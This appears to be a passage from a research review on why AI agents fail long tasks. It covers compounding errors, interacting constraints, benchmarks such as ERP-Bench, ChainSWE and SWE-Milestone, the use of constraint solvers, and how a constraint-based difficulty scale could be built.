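Rana and Ivanov tested five models in three settings. Some agents wrote code to control Odoo, some used its web pages through a browser tool, and some worked from screenshots with a mouse and keyboard. For the agents that wrote code, pass@5, the share of tasks solved at least once in five attempts, fell from 70.5% on easy tasks to 22.3% on hard ones. The table shows averages for the tasks and results for all attempts in the three settings.

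| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision variables in the solver's version | 20 | 79 | 97 |
| Production stations | 0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Checks in the grading program | 56 | 73 | 123 |
| Attempts that met every constraint | 41.5% | 25.1% | 11.4% |
| Attempts with full marks | 34.5% | 15.5% | 6.6% |

Agents did worse on tasks with more production stations, production orders, purchase orders, suppliers and component parts, and when the solver's version of the task had more variables and constraints. All of these counts partly measure task size, and they rise together as the generator makes tasks harder. The correlations therefore can't show whether agents fail because tasks have more constraints, more tightly linked constraints, or more work to do.

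Adding customers also adds constraints that hardly interact. About 63% of the checks concern customers' orders, and the grading program repeats them for every customer. Most are simple, such as whether an order has the right quantity and price.

Rana and Ivanov found almost no correlation between success and dependency depth (the number of levels in a product's parts list, where parts are themselves made from other parts), but they barely varied depth, so its effect remains untested. They give a similar explanation for why success didn't correlate with the share of demand that existing stock can cover. That is puzzling, because their settings let stock cover 75–92% of demand in one easy type of task and only 28–42% in a hard one.

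Longer checklists alone could explain most of the fall in success. If every check had the same independent chance of passing, going from 56 to 123 checks would reduce the share of attempts that meet every constraint from 41.5% to about 14%. The actual share is 11.4%.

But some kinds of check failed much more often than others. Among the failed attempts of agents that wrote code, 69% had purchases, production or deliveries that came too late, and 43% broke a rule about suppliers, such as a minimum order. Only 13% had a problem with creating, pricing or covering a customer's order, although those checks are the most common. Timing depends on several linked choices, because parts have to arrive before production starts and production has to finish before the customer's deadline. This pattern is the best evidence in ERP-Bench that linked constraints cause more trouble than a long list of simple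 ones. It isn't conclusive, since agents may find scheduling difficult even when only one delivery is involved.

In one failed attempt, GLM-5.1 correctly calculated that the company needed 64 new units, but scheduled production to start before the parts could arrive. After detecting that the production orders were invalid, it cancelled them and created new ones. It kept the purchase orders for the parts, which still referred to the cancelled production orders, and later tried to correct those references. The attempt failed six checks, but the failures were connected and should not be counted as six independent errors.

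### Broken constraints and poor plans

Across the ten combinations of model and setting that Rana and Ivanov tested in full, agents met every constraint in 25.9% of attempts and found an optimal plan in 17.4%. Plans that met every constraint averaged 93.4 out of 100 for closeness to the best possible result. The scoring is fairly strict, since a plan that costs 10% more than necessary gets only 61 points when the goal is to minimise spending. Agents evidently failed much more often by breaking constraints than by choosing an expensive plan that met them.

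The same is true of the decline from easy to hard tasks. The share of attempts that met every constraint fell by a factor of 3.6. Among those attempts, the share with full marks fell only from 83% to 58%, a factor of 1.4.

Part of the contrast comes from the grading. A plan that misses one of 120 checks by a day counts as a failure, while one that is slightly too expensive keeps most of its points. Plans that meet every constraint also come disproportionately from easy tasks, which have fewer ways to go wrong on cost.

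Agents sometimes break constraints that aren't hard to reconcile. In one task, the correct plan was to buy nothing. GPT-5.5 worked out that the company should accept only one order and already had enough stock to fill it. It placed a purchase order anyway, reasoning that "being explicit is important", and broke several rules about suppliers.

The way an agent operates the software can matter as much as the difficulty of the plan. With identical constraints, GPT-5.5 solved 73.0% of tasks at least once in five attempts when it wrote code, 23.7% when it used the browser tool and 16.7% when it worked from screenshots. Simple errors in customers' orders occurred in 13% of the failed attempts with code and 66% of those in the browser, where agents sometimes left a line blank or did not confirm the order. A scale based on constraints would give these tasks the same difficulty in every setting, so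 it would need a separate measure of how reliably an agent can enter an order.

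## Chains of software changes that build on each other

In a real software project, an agent's changes stay in the code, and its later changes have to work with them. Agents could fail long tasks more often simply because they have more chances to make a mistake, but also because earlier work makes later steps harder. To tell these effects apart, an experimenter has to compare how well the agent does a step in isolation with how well it does the same step within a longer task.

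### A half-life for agents

Length alone may be enough to explain METR's results. Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent fails at a constant rate per minute of human completion time. Its chance of success then falls in the same way as the chance that a radioactive atom has not yet decayed:

P(success) = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the agent's half-life, which is the same as its 50% time horizon. An agent with a 50% chance of getting Monday's work right has a 25% chance of getting both Monday's and Tuesday's right. The formula is p^n with minutes instead of stages, so it doesn't matter how the task is divided. A one-hour task has the same chance of success as six ten-minute tasks that must all succeed.

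The table compares this formula with METR's logistic curve for the imaginary agent described earlier, whose 50% horizon is two hours.

| Human completion time | Constant failure rate | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 24 minutes | 87% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 64% |
| 2 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 25% | 36% |
| 10 hours | 3% | 20% |

Ord drew both curves over the success rates of six agents and judged, without a formal statistical test, that they fit about equally well. He preferred the constant rate because it has one parameter instead of two. The constant rate also predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is 0.32 times its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

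If the half-life model is right, a task consists of many steps that must all succeed, and agents rarely recover from a mistake. People seem to do better. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at 12 hours. A constant failure rate would predict about 0.4% at 12 hours. (Ord gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the chance each time the length doubles, when it should halve with every additional hour and a half.)

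### The same curve from different causes

Ord has since concluded that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate". The hazard rate is the chance of failing at a given moment for an agent that hasn't failed yet. Ord changed his mind after Gus Hamilton fitted a more flexible curve, exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls during the task if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models, which suggests that an agent that gets through the first hour is less likely to fail in the second.

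However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a curve like this can also appear when the failure rate is constant within each task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its average success rate is 55% at one hour, 38% at two and 25% at four. A single constant rate that gives 55% at one hour would give 30% at two and 9% at four. The agent seems to fail less as it goes on only because most of its successes on long tasks come from the easier half. Ord had mentioned this possibility in a footnote. Zhao proves that such differences between tasks can fully account for METR's curve whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, and METR usually found a gap that large.

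Repeated runs can help test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. This holds even when tasks vary in difficulty, as long as the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. In METR's newer data, nine of the ten leading models succeeded on both shorter runs more often than on one run of a task twice as long, which suggests that the failure rate rises during a task. But the result disappeared for all ten when Zhao used only tasks with measured human times. The inference also assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task.

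Zhao tested a version of that last assumption with chains of arithmetic in which each step multiplies the previous number by one listed value and adds another. Qwen3-8B got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the chain ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of values, which added only 144 tokens to the prompt. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, also did worse on the first half of longer chains.

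A longer task can therefore make even its first steps harder, and dependence between steps may contribute little to this effect. When Zhao rewrote the steps as separate calculations, accuracy on the first 24 still fell as the task got longer, by 3.6 percentage points compared with 9.5 for chains. Zhao calls this comparison inconclusive. The separate calculations started at 99.9% accuracy, so in log-odds they got worse by more than the chains did. They also didn't require the model to look anything up in a list.

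### Mistakes in the history

An agent's earlier mistakes can make later steps harder too. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task is deep but has no interacting constraints.

All but the smallest models got the first addition right almost every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance would have been 86%. Sinha and colleagues also graded each addition separately, giving credit if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell in later turns.

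To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect. Their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose, even though the number of turns and the format stayed the same. A wrong total doesn't make the next addition any harder, so the task's difficulty doesn't explain the drop. The researchers suggest that models tend to continue the pattern in their context, so a history full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

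Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They worked out each total without referring to their previous answers. The effect may therefore be weaker in current agents, which generally use reasoning models. However, Sinha and colleagues also report it in agent benchmarks such as WebShop, a simulated online shop.

The "illusion" in the paper's title is that small gains in accuracy on short tasks look unimportant. If accuracy per step is constant at p, the number of steps an agent can complete with a 50% chance of success is about

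H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

Raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases H from 69 to 693. In a separate test, models had to add as many numbers as they could in a single answer. GPT-5 managed 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, and the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, 432. Those additions don't have to form a chain, because a model can add the numbers in any order.

### The horizon residual

Peng and colleagues propose a general way to check whether a whole task is harder than its parts. The experimenter divides the task into stages and runs the agent on each one from a checkpoint where the earlier stages are already complete. Multiplying the success rates gives an expected success rate for the whole task. The experimenter then has the agent do the whole task from start to finish and calculates the horizon residual:

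Γ = ln(P_expected / P_observed)

In their example of four repairs with an 80% success rate each, the expected success rate for the whole task is 41% and the observed rate is 10%, so the residual is ln(0.41/0.10), or about 1.41. A residual of zero would mean that the success rates of the separate stages correctly predict the success rate of the whole task. A negative residual would mean that the agent does better on the whole task than those rates predict, perhaps because feedback helps it fix earlier mistakes.

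The residual is also the sum of one term per stage, ln(q/r), where q is the stage's success rate when started from the checkpoint and r is its success rate in full runs that have gone well up to that point. In a hypothetical example from Peng and colleagues, the terms for the four repairs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1. The third term, the largest, corresponds to a fall in the success rate from 80% to 44%.

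The trouble may have started before the third repair. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang and colleagues had a language model trace the errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. The error typically occurred about 18% of the way through the run and became visible much later. In 72% of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only about one in eight of those cases.

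Estimating a residual precisely also takes many runs. With 50 runs of each repair and 50 of the whole task, Peng and colleagues' approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 2.3 for the example. Even a precise residual doesn't identify a cause, because a checkpoint can change several things at once. It replaces the agent's earlier work with correct work, may clear the conversation history, and may reveal which part of the code needs attention. Peng and colleagues recommend changing one of these at a time. They found no published study that carried out the whole procedure.

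### Three bugs in a row

*ChainSWE* (Jin, Tung and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring agent reliability by interacting constraints. It collects 304 real bugs from 54 Python projects into 100 chains, 97 of which have exactly three bugs. The official fixes in each chain overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Seven models worked on every bug under two conditions, once with the official fixes for the earlier bugs already in the code and once with the agent's own earlier changes instead.

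On average, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started from correct code and 36.5% when they started from their own. The gap appears only after the first bug:

| | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting from correct code | 55% | 63% | 65% |
| Starting from the agent's own code | 56% | 35% | 22% |
| Prediction if one failure ruins every later fix | 55% | 35% | 23% |

The first two rows are averages over the seven models. Later bugs aren't harder in themselves, since agents fixed slightly more of them than of the earlier bugs when the code was correct. The last row is calculated from the first, assuming that an agent does as well as usual while all its earlier fixes are right and fails every later bug once one of them is wrong. This assumption reproduces the decline almost exactly.

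If the rule is roughly right, inherited errors should hardly change how often agents complete a whole chain, because they only do damage once the chain has already failed. This is consistent with the results, in which agents fixed every bug in 20.0% of chains when they started each bug from correct code and in 17.0% when they built on their own work. Using these as the expected and observed success rates gives a horizon residual of about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the example. With 100 chains, the three-point difference could be due to chance.

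Dependence between the fixes matters mainly to a team that wants as many fixes as possible, because accumulated errors reduce the number it gets by more than a third. These errors make little difference to a team that needs all three fixes, since the agent would probably have failed to fix at least one bug anyway.

Jin and colleagues describe how one failure leads to another. In the MONAI project, the official fix for an early bug changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. It later made a correct change for another bug, but the test failed because it relied on the parts missing from the first fix. In another project, an agent rewrote three files unrelated to the bug, which caused eight tests for a later bug to fail. Among the failures that Jin and colleagues could trace to a single shared file, missing changes outnumbered unnecessary ones by about nine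 to one.

In most of these traceable failures, therefore, the agent had left out something that later work needed. It usually hadn't made a choice that ruled out a later one, so these failures fit dependency depth better than interacting constraints.

In the simplest of the three agent setups, 318 of the 663 failures on later bugs were on bugs that the same model had fixed when it started from correct code. That share is uncertain, because an agent that fixes a bug only some of the time may succeed in one run and fail in the other by chance.

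Letting agents keep their conversation history from one bug to the next made almost no difference on average (they fixed 36.9% of bugs with it and 36.5% without). The damage evidently came from the code rather than from the transcript, as it had in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. GPT-5.5 was the exception, improving from 42.2% to 46.8% with its history.

Jin and colleagues' choice of chains limits what their results can show. They kept only chains in which another model, Qwen3.7-Max, could fix more than half the bugs when starting from correct code. They included no chains of unrelated bugs for comparison, so the results don't show how much of the decline comes from working on overlapping code. Some later tests require details that the earlier bug reports never mention, so a few failures were unavoidable.

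### Milestones in a growing codebase

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences. It divided the history of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, each a group of related changes with one purpose. A language model helped map the dependencies between them. An agent receives a new milestone once it has submitted all the milestones that the new one depends on, and it works on the same code throughout.

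Agents scored over 80% when each milestone started from the project's correct code. When they built on their own work, the best score was 38.03%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Neither figure is a success rate, so the 42-percentage-point difference doesn't show how much less often agents succeed when they build on their earlier work.

The score combines two measures. Recall is the share of the milestone's required tests that the agent made pass. Precision compares the tests it fixed with the existing tests it broke:

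precision = (fixed + 1) / (fixed + broken + 1)

The score for a milestone is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). An average milestone has about 17 required tests and 6,218 existing ones. If an agent makes all 17 required tests pass but breaks 100 existing ones, its recall is 100%, its precision is 15%, and its score is 26%. A single error in a widely used function could break that many tests and lower the score of every later milestone until the agent fixes it.

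The score gives partial credit for unfinished work. Deng and colleagues also report how often agents passed every test for a milestone. On that stricter measure, the best result in continuous work was 13.37%, by Gemini 3 Pro. The run with the top score of 38.03% passed every test on 8.46% of milestones.

Even if both figures were success rates, 80% would be the wrong prediction for continuous work, as Peng and colleagues point out. The prediction would have to combine the separate results along the chains of dependencies. Suppose an agent completes each milestone 80% of the time when all the earlier ones are right and never when one of them is wrong. Its success rate, averaged across the milestones, would be 54% in a chain of five and 36% in a chain of ten. The rate would fall well below 80% even though no milestone had become harder for an agent that had completed the earlier ones correctly.

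On the machine-learning library scikit-learn, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work, using the same metric. It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from compounding errors and how much from additional difficulty.

Agents scored lower on milestones that came later and on those deeper in the dependency graph. Later milestones tend to be deeper, so the scores don't show which factor matters. Agents kept adding features at a fairly steady rate throughout a project, while their precision stopped improving because the tests they had broken piled up. But in the middle of a project, agents typically needed about 17% fewer turns than when they did the same milestones in isolation, probably because they already knew the code from earlier work.

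### Making tasks longer on purpose

The software benchmarks take their sequences from real projects, so experimenters can't choose how long or deep the sequences are. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) instead built tasks of increasing length for HORIZON, a benchmark that covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. They measure a task's length by the fewest useful actions needed to complete it, so an agent's failed attempts don't count. Finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200, for example, takes eight actions.

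A depth extension lengthens a task by inserting steps that the agent can't skip, such as one or two permission checks in an operating system or two or three filters in a database query. A breadth extension joins several independent tasks into one, and may add actions for switching between them or checking that one hasn't disturbed another. For example, a robot that has stacked some cubes might have to check that they're still in place before it moves on to a sphere.

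Wang, Bai and colleagues collected more than 3,100 runs by versions of GPT-5 and Claude, and a language model sorted the failures into seven types, which can overlap:

- The agent misses a change in its environment, such as a command that failed.
- It misunderstands the instructions, or the instructions are unclear.
- It makes a false assumption, for example that every database table has a certain column.
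- It plans badly, for example by deleting a backup before it has finished copying the data.
- Its earlier errors accumulate.
- It runs into the limits of its memory.
- It forgets a condition that it knew about earlier.

Planning and memory failures became dominant as tasks got longer. Forgotten conditions are especially relevant to interacting constraints, because an agent can't reconcile a choice with a condition it has forgotten. The failure labels describe how a run went wrong but don't show what caused it. On a sample of 40 runs, the model's labels agreed well with a human expert's (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement), while two human annotators agreed less with each other (0.61).

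HORIZON can't show whether length or structure causes the failures, because its design increases both together. Every extension adds actions and raises the benchmark's measure of structural depth, which counts nested goals and branches. Even joining two independent tasks raises this depth from 1 to 2.

Comparing depth and breadth extensions of the same length may not isolate the effect of structure, because Wang, Bai and colleagues consider depth extensions better suited to operating systems and databases, and breadth extensions better suited to websites and robots. If they applied them that way, any difference in results could come from the kind of work instead. A cleaner test would use tasks of one kind with the same number of equally difficult stages and vary only how many stages depend on earlier ones, as Peng and colleagues propose.

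## What changes when an agent can use a constraint solver

In most of the experiments so far, the model had to work out which choices fit together. An agent that can run programs can instead use a constraint solver such as Z3, the program that counted conflicts in the logic grid puzzles. The number of interacting constraints may therefore measure difficulty only for an agent that has to track them itself. The number of constraints in a trip or a production plan could hardly matter to an agent with a solver, just as the number of digits in a multiplication hardly matters to someone with a calculator.

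### Scheduling four meetings

Suppose a manager asks an agent to schedule a budget meeting, a client call, a design review and a job interview on Tuesday. Each takes an hour, the start times are 9, 10, 11 and 12, and the manager has to attend all four. The budget meeting must come before the client call, the client isn't free before 11, and the job candidate has to leave by 11.

The agent first turns the request into variables and constraints. The variables B, C, D and I are the starting times of the budget meeting, the call, the design review and the interview, and the constraints are:

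- B, C, D and I are all different
- B < C
- C ≥ 11
- I ≤ 10

The agent then runs the solver. Six of the 24 possible orders satisfy all the constraints, and the solver returns one of them, with the interview at 9, the budget meeting at 10, the call at 11 and the design review at 12.

Next, the agent checks the answer. The schedule meets every constraint on the list, but the office calendar shows that Leo, who is presenting the design, leaves at noon. The manager never mentioned this. The agent adds D ≤ 11 and runs the solver again. Four schedules remain, all with the client call at 12.

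The solver searches through the possible orders, so the agent doesn't have to, even with forty meetings. *A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the work of writing a problem down should grow in proportion to its length, while the number of combinations grows exponentially. The agent can also write down each constraint without considering the others, so how tightly they interact should no longer matter.

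An agent with a solver still has to notice every constraint and state it correctly. If it gets each one right 98% of the time, independently, it will get all of them right 82% of the time when there are ten and 45% of the time when there are forty. So with a solver, only the number of constraints should matter, as with the independent edits in the compounding formula.

Missing constraints are also easy to overlook. Four of the six original schedules happened to suit Leo. If the solver had returned one of those, the schedule would have worked and nobody would have noticed that the list was incomplete.

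### Travel planning with solvers and checkers

Solvers brought early gains on the TravelPlanner benchmark. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had a language model break each request into written steps, translate the steps into code, and run the code with the Z3 solver. With Claude 3 Opus, this method solved 93.9% of the test requests. On a smaller set it solved 93.3%, compared with 10.0% for o1-preview without a solver. Z3 usually needed less than a minute, and only 1.3% of requests exceeded the 30-minute limit.

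When no trip satisfies a request, the solver can report which constraints conflict. In the meeting example, if the client were also busy at 12, the call would have to be at 11, leaving two hours for the other three meetings. Hao and colleagues used such reports to help the model suggest changes to impossible requests. The model found an acceptable change for 78.6% of simulated customers on average, compared with 25.2% without the solver. The version without a solver had only one round of suggestions instead of ten, which may explain part of the gap.

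However, the researchers had done much of the work of identifying constraints in advance. They wrote examples showing how to express TravelPlanner's constraints in code and adjusted the instructions using its training requests. They had to add descriptions for new types of constraint. Other systems are less flexible because the model only fills in a form for a separate planning program. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on route planning, points out that such a program supports a fixed set of constraints, however well the model understands the request.

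*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes leaving the search to the model and using other programs only to check its plans. The checkers list what is wrong with each plan, and the model tries again. This raised success on Blocksworld to 82% within 15 rounds, but to only about 10% when the names were disguised, because the model rarely came up with a plausible plan. On TravelPlanner, Hao and colleagues report that the method reached 65% with o1-preview.

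The claim in the paper's title hasn't held up, since Gemini 3.1 Pro later solved more planning problems without tools than the best specialised planner. But checkers are still useful. Lee and colleagues got their high score on TravelPlanner by using the same kind of feedback. Checkers can also cover requirements that are hard to write for a solver, such as whether a plan matches a person's taste.

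### CP-Agent

*CP-Agent* (Szeider, 2025) tested an agent that follows much the same procedure as in the meeting example. It writes constraints in Python, runs a solver, reads the result and revises its code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent solved all 101 problems in CP-Bench, which include schedules, packing problems and puzzles, in each of three runs. It took 52 seconds per problem on average.

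One puzzle required replacing letters with digits so that a sum of 20-digit numbers was correct. The agent first treated each number as a single variable, which caused an error because the numbers were too large for the solver. It then rewrote the constraints column by column, with a variable for each carry, and found the answer.

The perfect score came after Szeider had clarified 31 problem statements. One routing problem hadn't specified whether to round distances or cut off the decimals, which can change the best route. People also find it hard to state constraints correctly. Szeider corrected 19 of the reference solutions, ten because they contained extra constraints that rejected valid answers and nine because they had errors in their logic. The result shows that an agent can state constraints reliably when the text is clear, but most requests don't get this kind of editing.

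Szeider also tried six models on ten of the problems. The three weakest solved between 80% and 87%, and 8 of their 15 failures were on one problem, a basketball schedule with nine categories of constraint. This suggests that having many kinds of constraint can still cause failures when a solver does the search, but the evidence comes from only one problem.

In another experiment, Szeider gave the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 a tool for keeping a task list. On 20 hard problems, with three runs each, successes fell from 52 to 45 of 60 runs. On 20 easy problems they rose from 59 to 60, but the model used almost three times as many tokens. Most of the fall came from three problems that Haiku always solved without the list and never solved with it. One was the puzzle about taking a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river. The list helped on three other hard problems, so the overall difference could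 be chance. Still, there's no sign that the agent needed help keeping track of steps.

### Errors in stating and errors in solving

To measure how well an agent states constraints, an experimenter can compare its list with a correct one. *Peering Inside the Black Box* (2025) proposes two measures:

recall = correct constraints the agent wrote / all constraints it should have written

precision = correct constraints the agent wrote / all constraints it wrote

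In the meeting example, the agent's first list had four of the five necessary constraints and no wrong ones, so its recall was 80% and its precision 100%. Grading only the final answer can hide low recall. The survey *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026) cites a case where a model found the best possible value with only half the constraints, because the missing ones happened not to affect that value.

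*Formalize, Don't Optimize* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the same models with and without a solver. For each of 100 kinds of problem, a model wrote a program. It either had to write its own search or could state the constraints for the solver OR-Tools. The researchers ran the programs on 4,577 cases in total. The table shows the results when the instructions asked only for a correct program.

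| Model | Correct, own search | Correct, with solver | Wrong, with solver | No answer, with solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 63.4% | 70.2% | 8.4% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60.6% | 71.6% | 10.0% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.1% | 43.9% | 8.4% | 47.7% |

The solver helped every model, but by less than in travel planning. Most cases without an answer hit the 256-second time limit. The solver still has to search, and some problems with tightly linked constraints are slow to solve with any known method. The structure of the constraints can therefore still affect how much computing time an agent with a solver needs.

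The wrong answers mostly came from mistranslating the problem. Wang, Song and colleagues examined 750 of the 837 answers in the most common category of error and found this cause in all of them. In 38%, the model had left out one or two constraints from a long description. In another 36%, it had confused the output format. In 16%, it had mistaken the problem for a famous one and written the usual constraints for that, and in the rest it had misread special values in the data. *SemOPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern among the 40 errors its own system still made. Of these, 28 were in the mathematical description of the problem, with more than half of the 28 involving constraints, and only three were in the solver code.

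The main type of error may change as models get stronger. In *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimization problems, wrongly specified constraints were the most common type of error for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1%. For the newer Claude Fable 5, programming errors were the most common, at 32.0%.

Success also falls as constraints are added, even when a program does the searching. Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues had six models write programs to solve scheduling tasks and logic puzzles. In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, the programs solved the fifth of problems with the most constraints less than half as often as the fifth with the fewest. The researchers attributed most of the errors they inspected to wrongly stated constraints. For example, one model wrote 9:16 instead of 9:18. If each added constraint brings another chance of such an error, success would decline in this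 way even if the constraints didn't interact. But the models also had to write the search code themselves, so some of the decline may come from having to write more complicated programs.

In *Language Model as Planner and Formalizer under Constraints*, Huang, Mohan and colleagues (2025) added a single sentence to planning problems such as Blocksworld, for example requiring the agent to move the yellow block immediately after the red one. Success fell by about half, both when models wrote plans themselves and when they described the problem for a solver. *OPT-Engine* (2026) also found that extra constraints sharply reduced accuracy, while more complicated wording hardly affected it. A constraint can therefore make a task harder even when a solver does the searching.

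*Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers* (Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates stating constraints from solving them. The researchers told models to write a program and leave the solving to it, but 85% of the models' reasoning included attempts to solve the problem. The researchers then replaced all the names, times and places in two scheduling tasks with placeholders such as Person1 and T1, and gave the real values only to the finished program. This removed 97% of the tokens spent on solving, and accuracy didn't fall, so the models could state the constraints just as well without working out an answer.

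### Constraints that nobody states at the start

A solver can only use the constraints it is given, and people leave many of them unstated. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) describes a question that spread online in February 2026, about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but only 5 of 53 models consistently said so. A solver wouldn't help a model that doesn't include that constraint.

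A model may fail to use a hidden constraint even when it has the relevant information. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) detected the hidden constraint in the internal activity of two open-weight models with more than 88% accuracy, but the models often ignored it in their answers.

Agents can sometimes discover unstated constraints by inspecting their environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested this with 205 simulated tasks on a phone or computer. For example, if a user asks an agent to delete old documents to free up space, the agent should first check whether the documents are backed up. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, met all the requirements in 48.3% of the tasks. The score is low partly because the test includes only tasks that at least one leading model had failed. But GPT-5.6 did about as badly on travellers'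 unstated needs in TREK.

Other constraints are vague, or people work them out only when they see a proposal. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026) tests agents on a school scheduling problem in which simulated parties with different priorities react to the agent's suggestions. The agent can't list all the constraints at the start because the parties haven't told it all of them.

Interaction between constraints can also matter again when the agent discovers one of them late. Suppose the agent had booked the client for 11 before it learned that Leo leaves at noon. The other three meetings would then have to fit into the hours starting at 9 and 10, and no schedule would work. The solver could prove this immediately, but it couldn't undo the booking. The agent would have needed to check Leo's calendar before booking the client.

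### Solvers also save people time

Human completion time also depends on the available tools. A person might need two hours to arrange forty meetings by hand and ten minutes with scheduling software. The constraints would be the same in both cases, but METR's method would give the task two different lengths. Timing people with the same tools as the agents makes the comparison fair, but the task's length still depends on which tools those are.

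Giving an agent a constraint solver doesn't change the number of constraints in a task, but it changes how that number relates to success. An agent that fails on tightly linked constraints without a solver may fail with one only when the list of constraints is long or incomplete. Success rates are therefore hard to interpret, whether tasks are measured by constraints or by duration, unless the experimenter reports which tools the agent had. Human completion times are comparable only if the people had the same tools.

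## How a scale based on constraints could be built and tested

METR measures agents in hours, but its method would also work with other units. Nguyen and Fithian call the general method capability anchoring and describe it in three steps:

1. Use the agents' successes and failures to estimate how difficult each task is and how able each agent is.
2. Work out how difficulty rises with an outside annotation, which is a number that somebody has recorded for every task, such as human completion time.
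3. Find the value of the annotation at which an agent has an even chance of success. That value expresses the agent's ability in the annotation's units.

The Lexile Framework does something similar for reading. Nguyen and Fithian suggest that human time may not be the best annotation in fields such as robotics. If tasks were annotated with their number of interacting constraints instead, the third step would give results like "this agent has an even chance of completing tasks with six interacting constraints".

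### Estimating difficulty before choosing a unit

*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) estimated difficulty without using any human times. It applied item-response theory, the method from educational testing that Nguyen and Fithian also used, to models' combined results on METR's tasks and four other benchmarks. For METR's tasks, the logarithm of human time rose roughly linearly with the estimated difficulty (R² = 0.81). Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human time.

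Liu and colleagues then used this line to infer human times for the other benchmarks. On Cybench, a set of computer security challenges, 92.3% of the inferred times were between half and twice the recorded human time, though the fit was looser (R² = 0.45). They left out challenges that no model had solved, because the method can't estimate their difficulty. They also estimated that the time horizon of leading models doubles about every six months, close to METR's figure of 207 days.

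Once the difficulties are fixed, researchers can fairly compare how well human time and a count of constraints predict them. They could use existing results and would only need to add the counts. They wouldn't need results for every model on every task. Liu and colleagues had about half of these results, and discarding half of those barely changed the order of the tasks (a rank correlation of 0.97).

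The comparison needs times measured with people, not the times that BRIDGE infers. The inferred times are estimated difficulties converted into minutes, so they would predict difficulty perfectly and leave nothing for constraints to explain.

*Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) also warns that estimated difficulties can reflect more than the work itself, including strict grading, random noise, how familiar a task is, and whether it is possible at all. Strict grading is a particular problem here because tasks with more constraints usually have longer checklists.

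### Time and constraints in one equation

To find out whether constraints add anything to human time, a researcher can put both into one equation:

logit(p) = a − b·log2(time) − c·constraints

Here p is the agent's chance of success, and logit(p) is the log-odds of success. The number a reflects the agent's ability, b is how much the log-odds fall when the human time doubles, and c is how much they fall when one interacting constraint is added.

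The table shows what this equation predicts for an imaginary agent. All the numbers are invented. Short tasks take a person 32 minutes and long ones 128 minutes. Loose tasks have 2 interacting constraints and tight ones have 10.

| What matters | a | b | c | Short, loose | Short, tight | Long, loose | Long, tight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 4.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 69% | 69% | 31% | 31% |
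| Constraints only | 1.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 69% | 31% | 69% | 31% |
| Both | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 69% | 50% | 50% | 31% |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The first three rows give the same predictions for short, loose tasks and for long, tight ones. A benchmark containing only those two kinds can't show whether time or constraints cause the failures, however much data it produces. Short, tight tasks and long, loose ones distinguish the explanations, but METR deliberately leaves out most of the long, loose ones.

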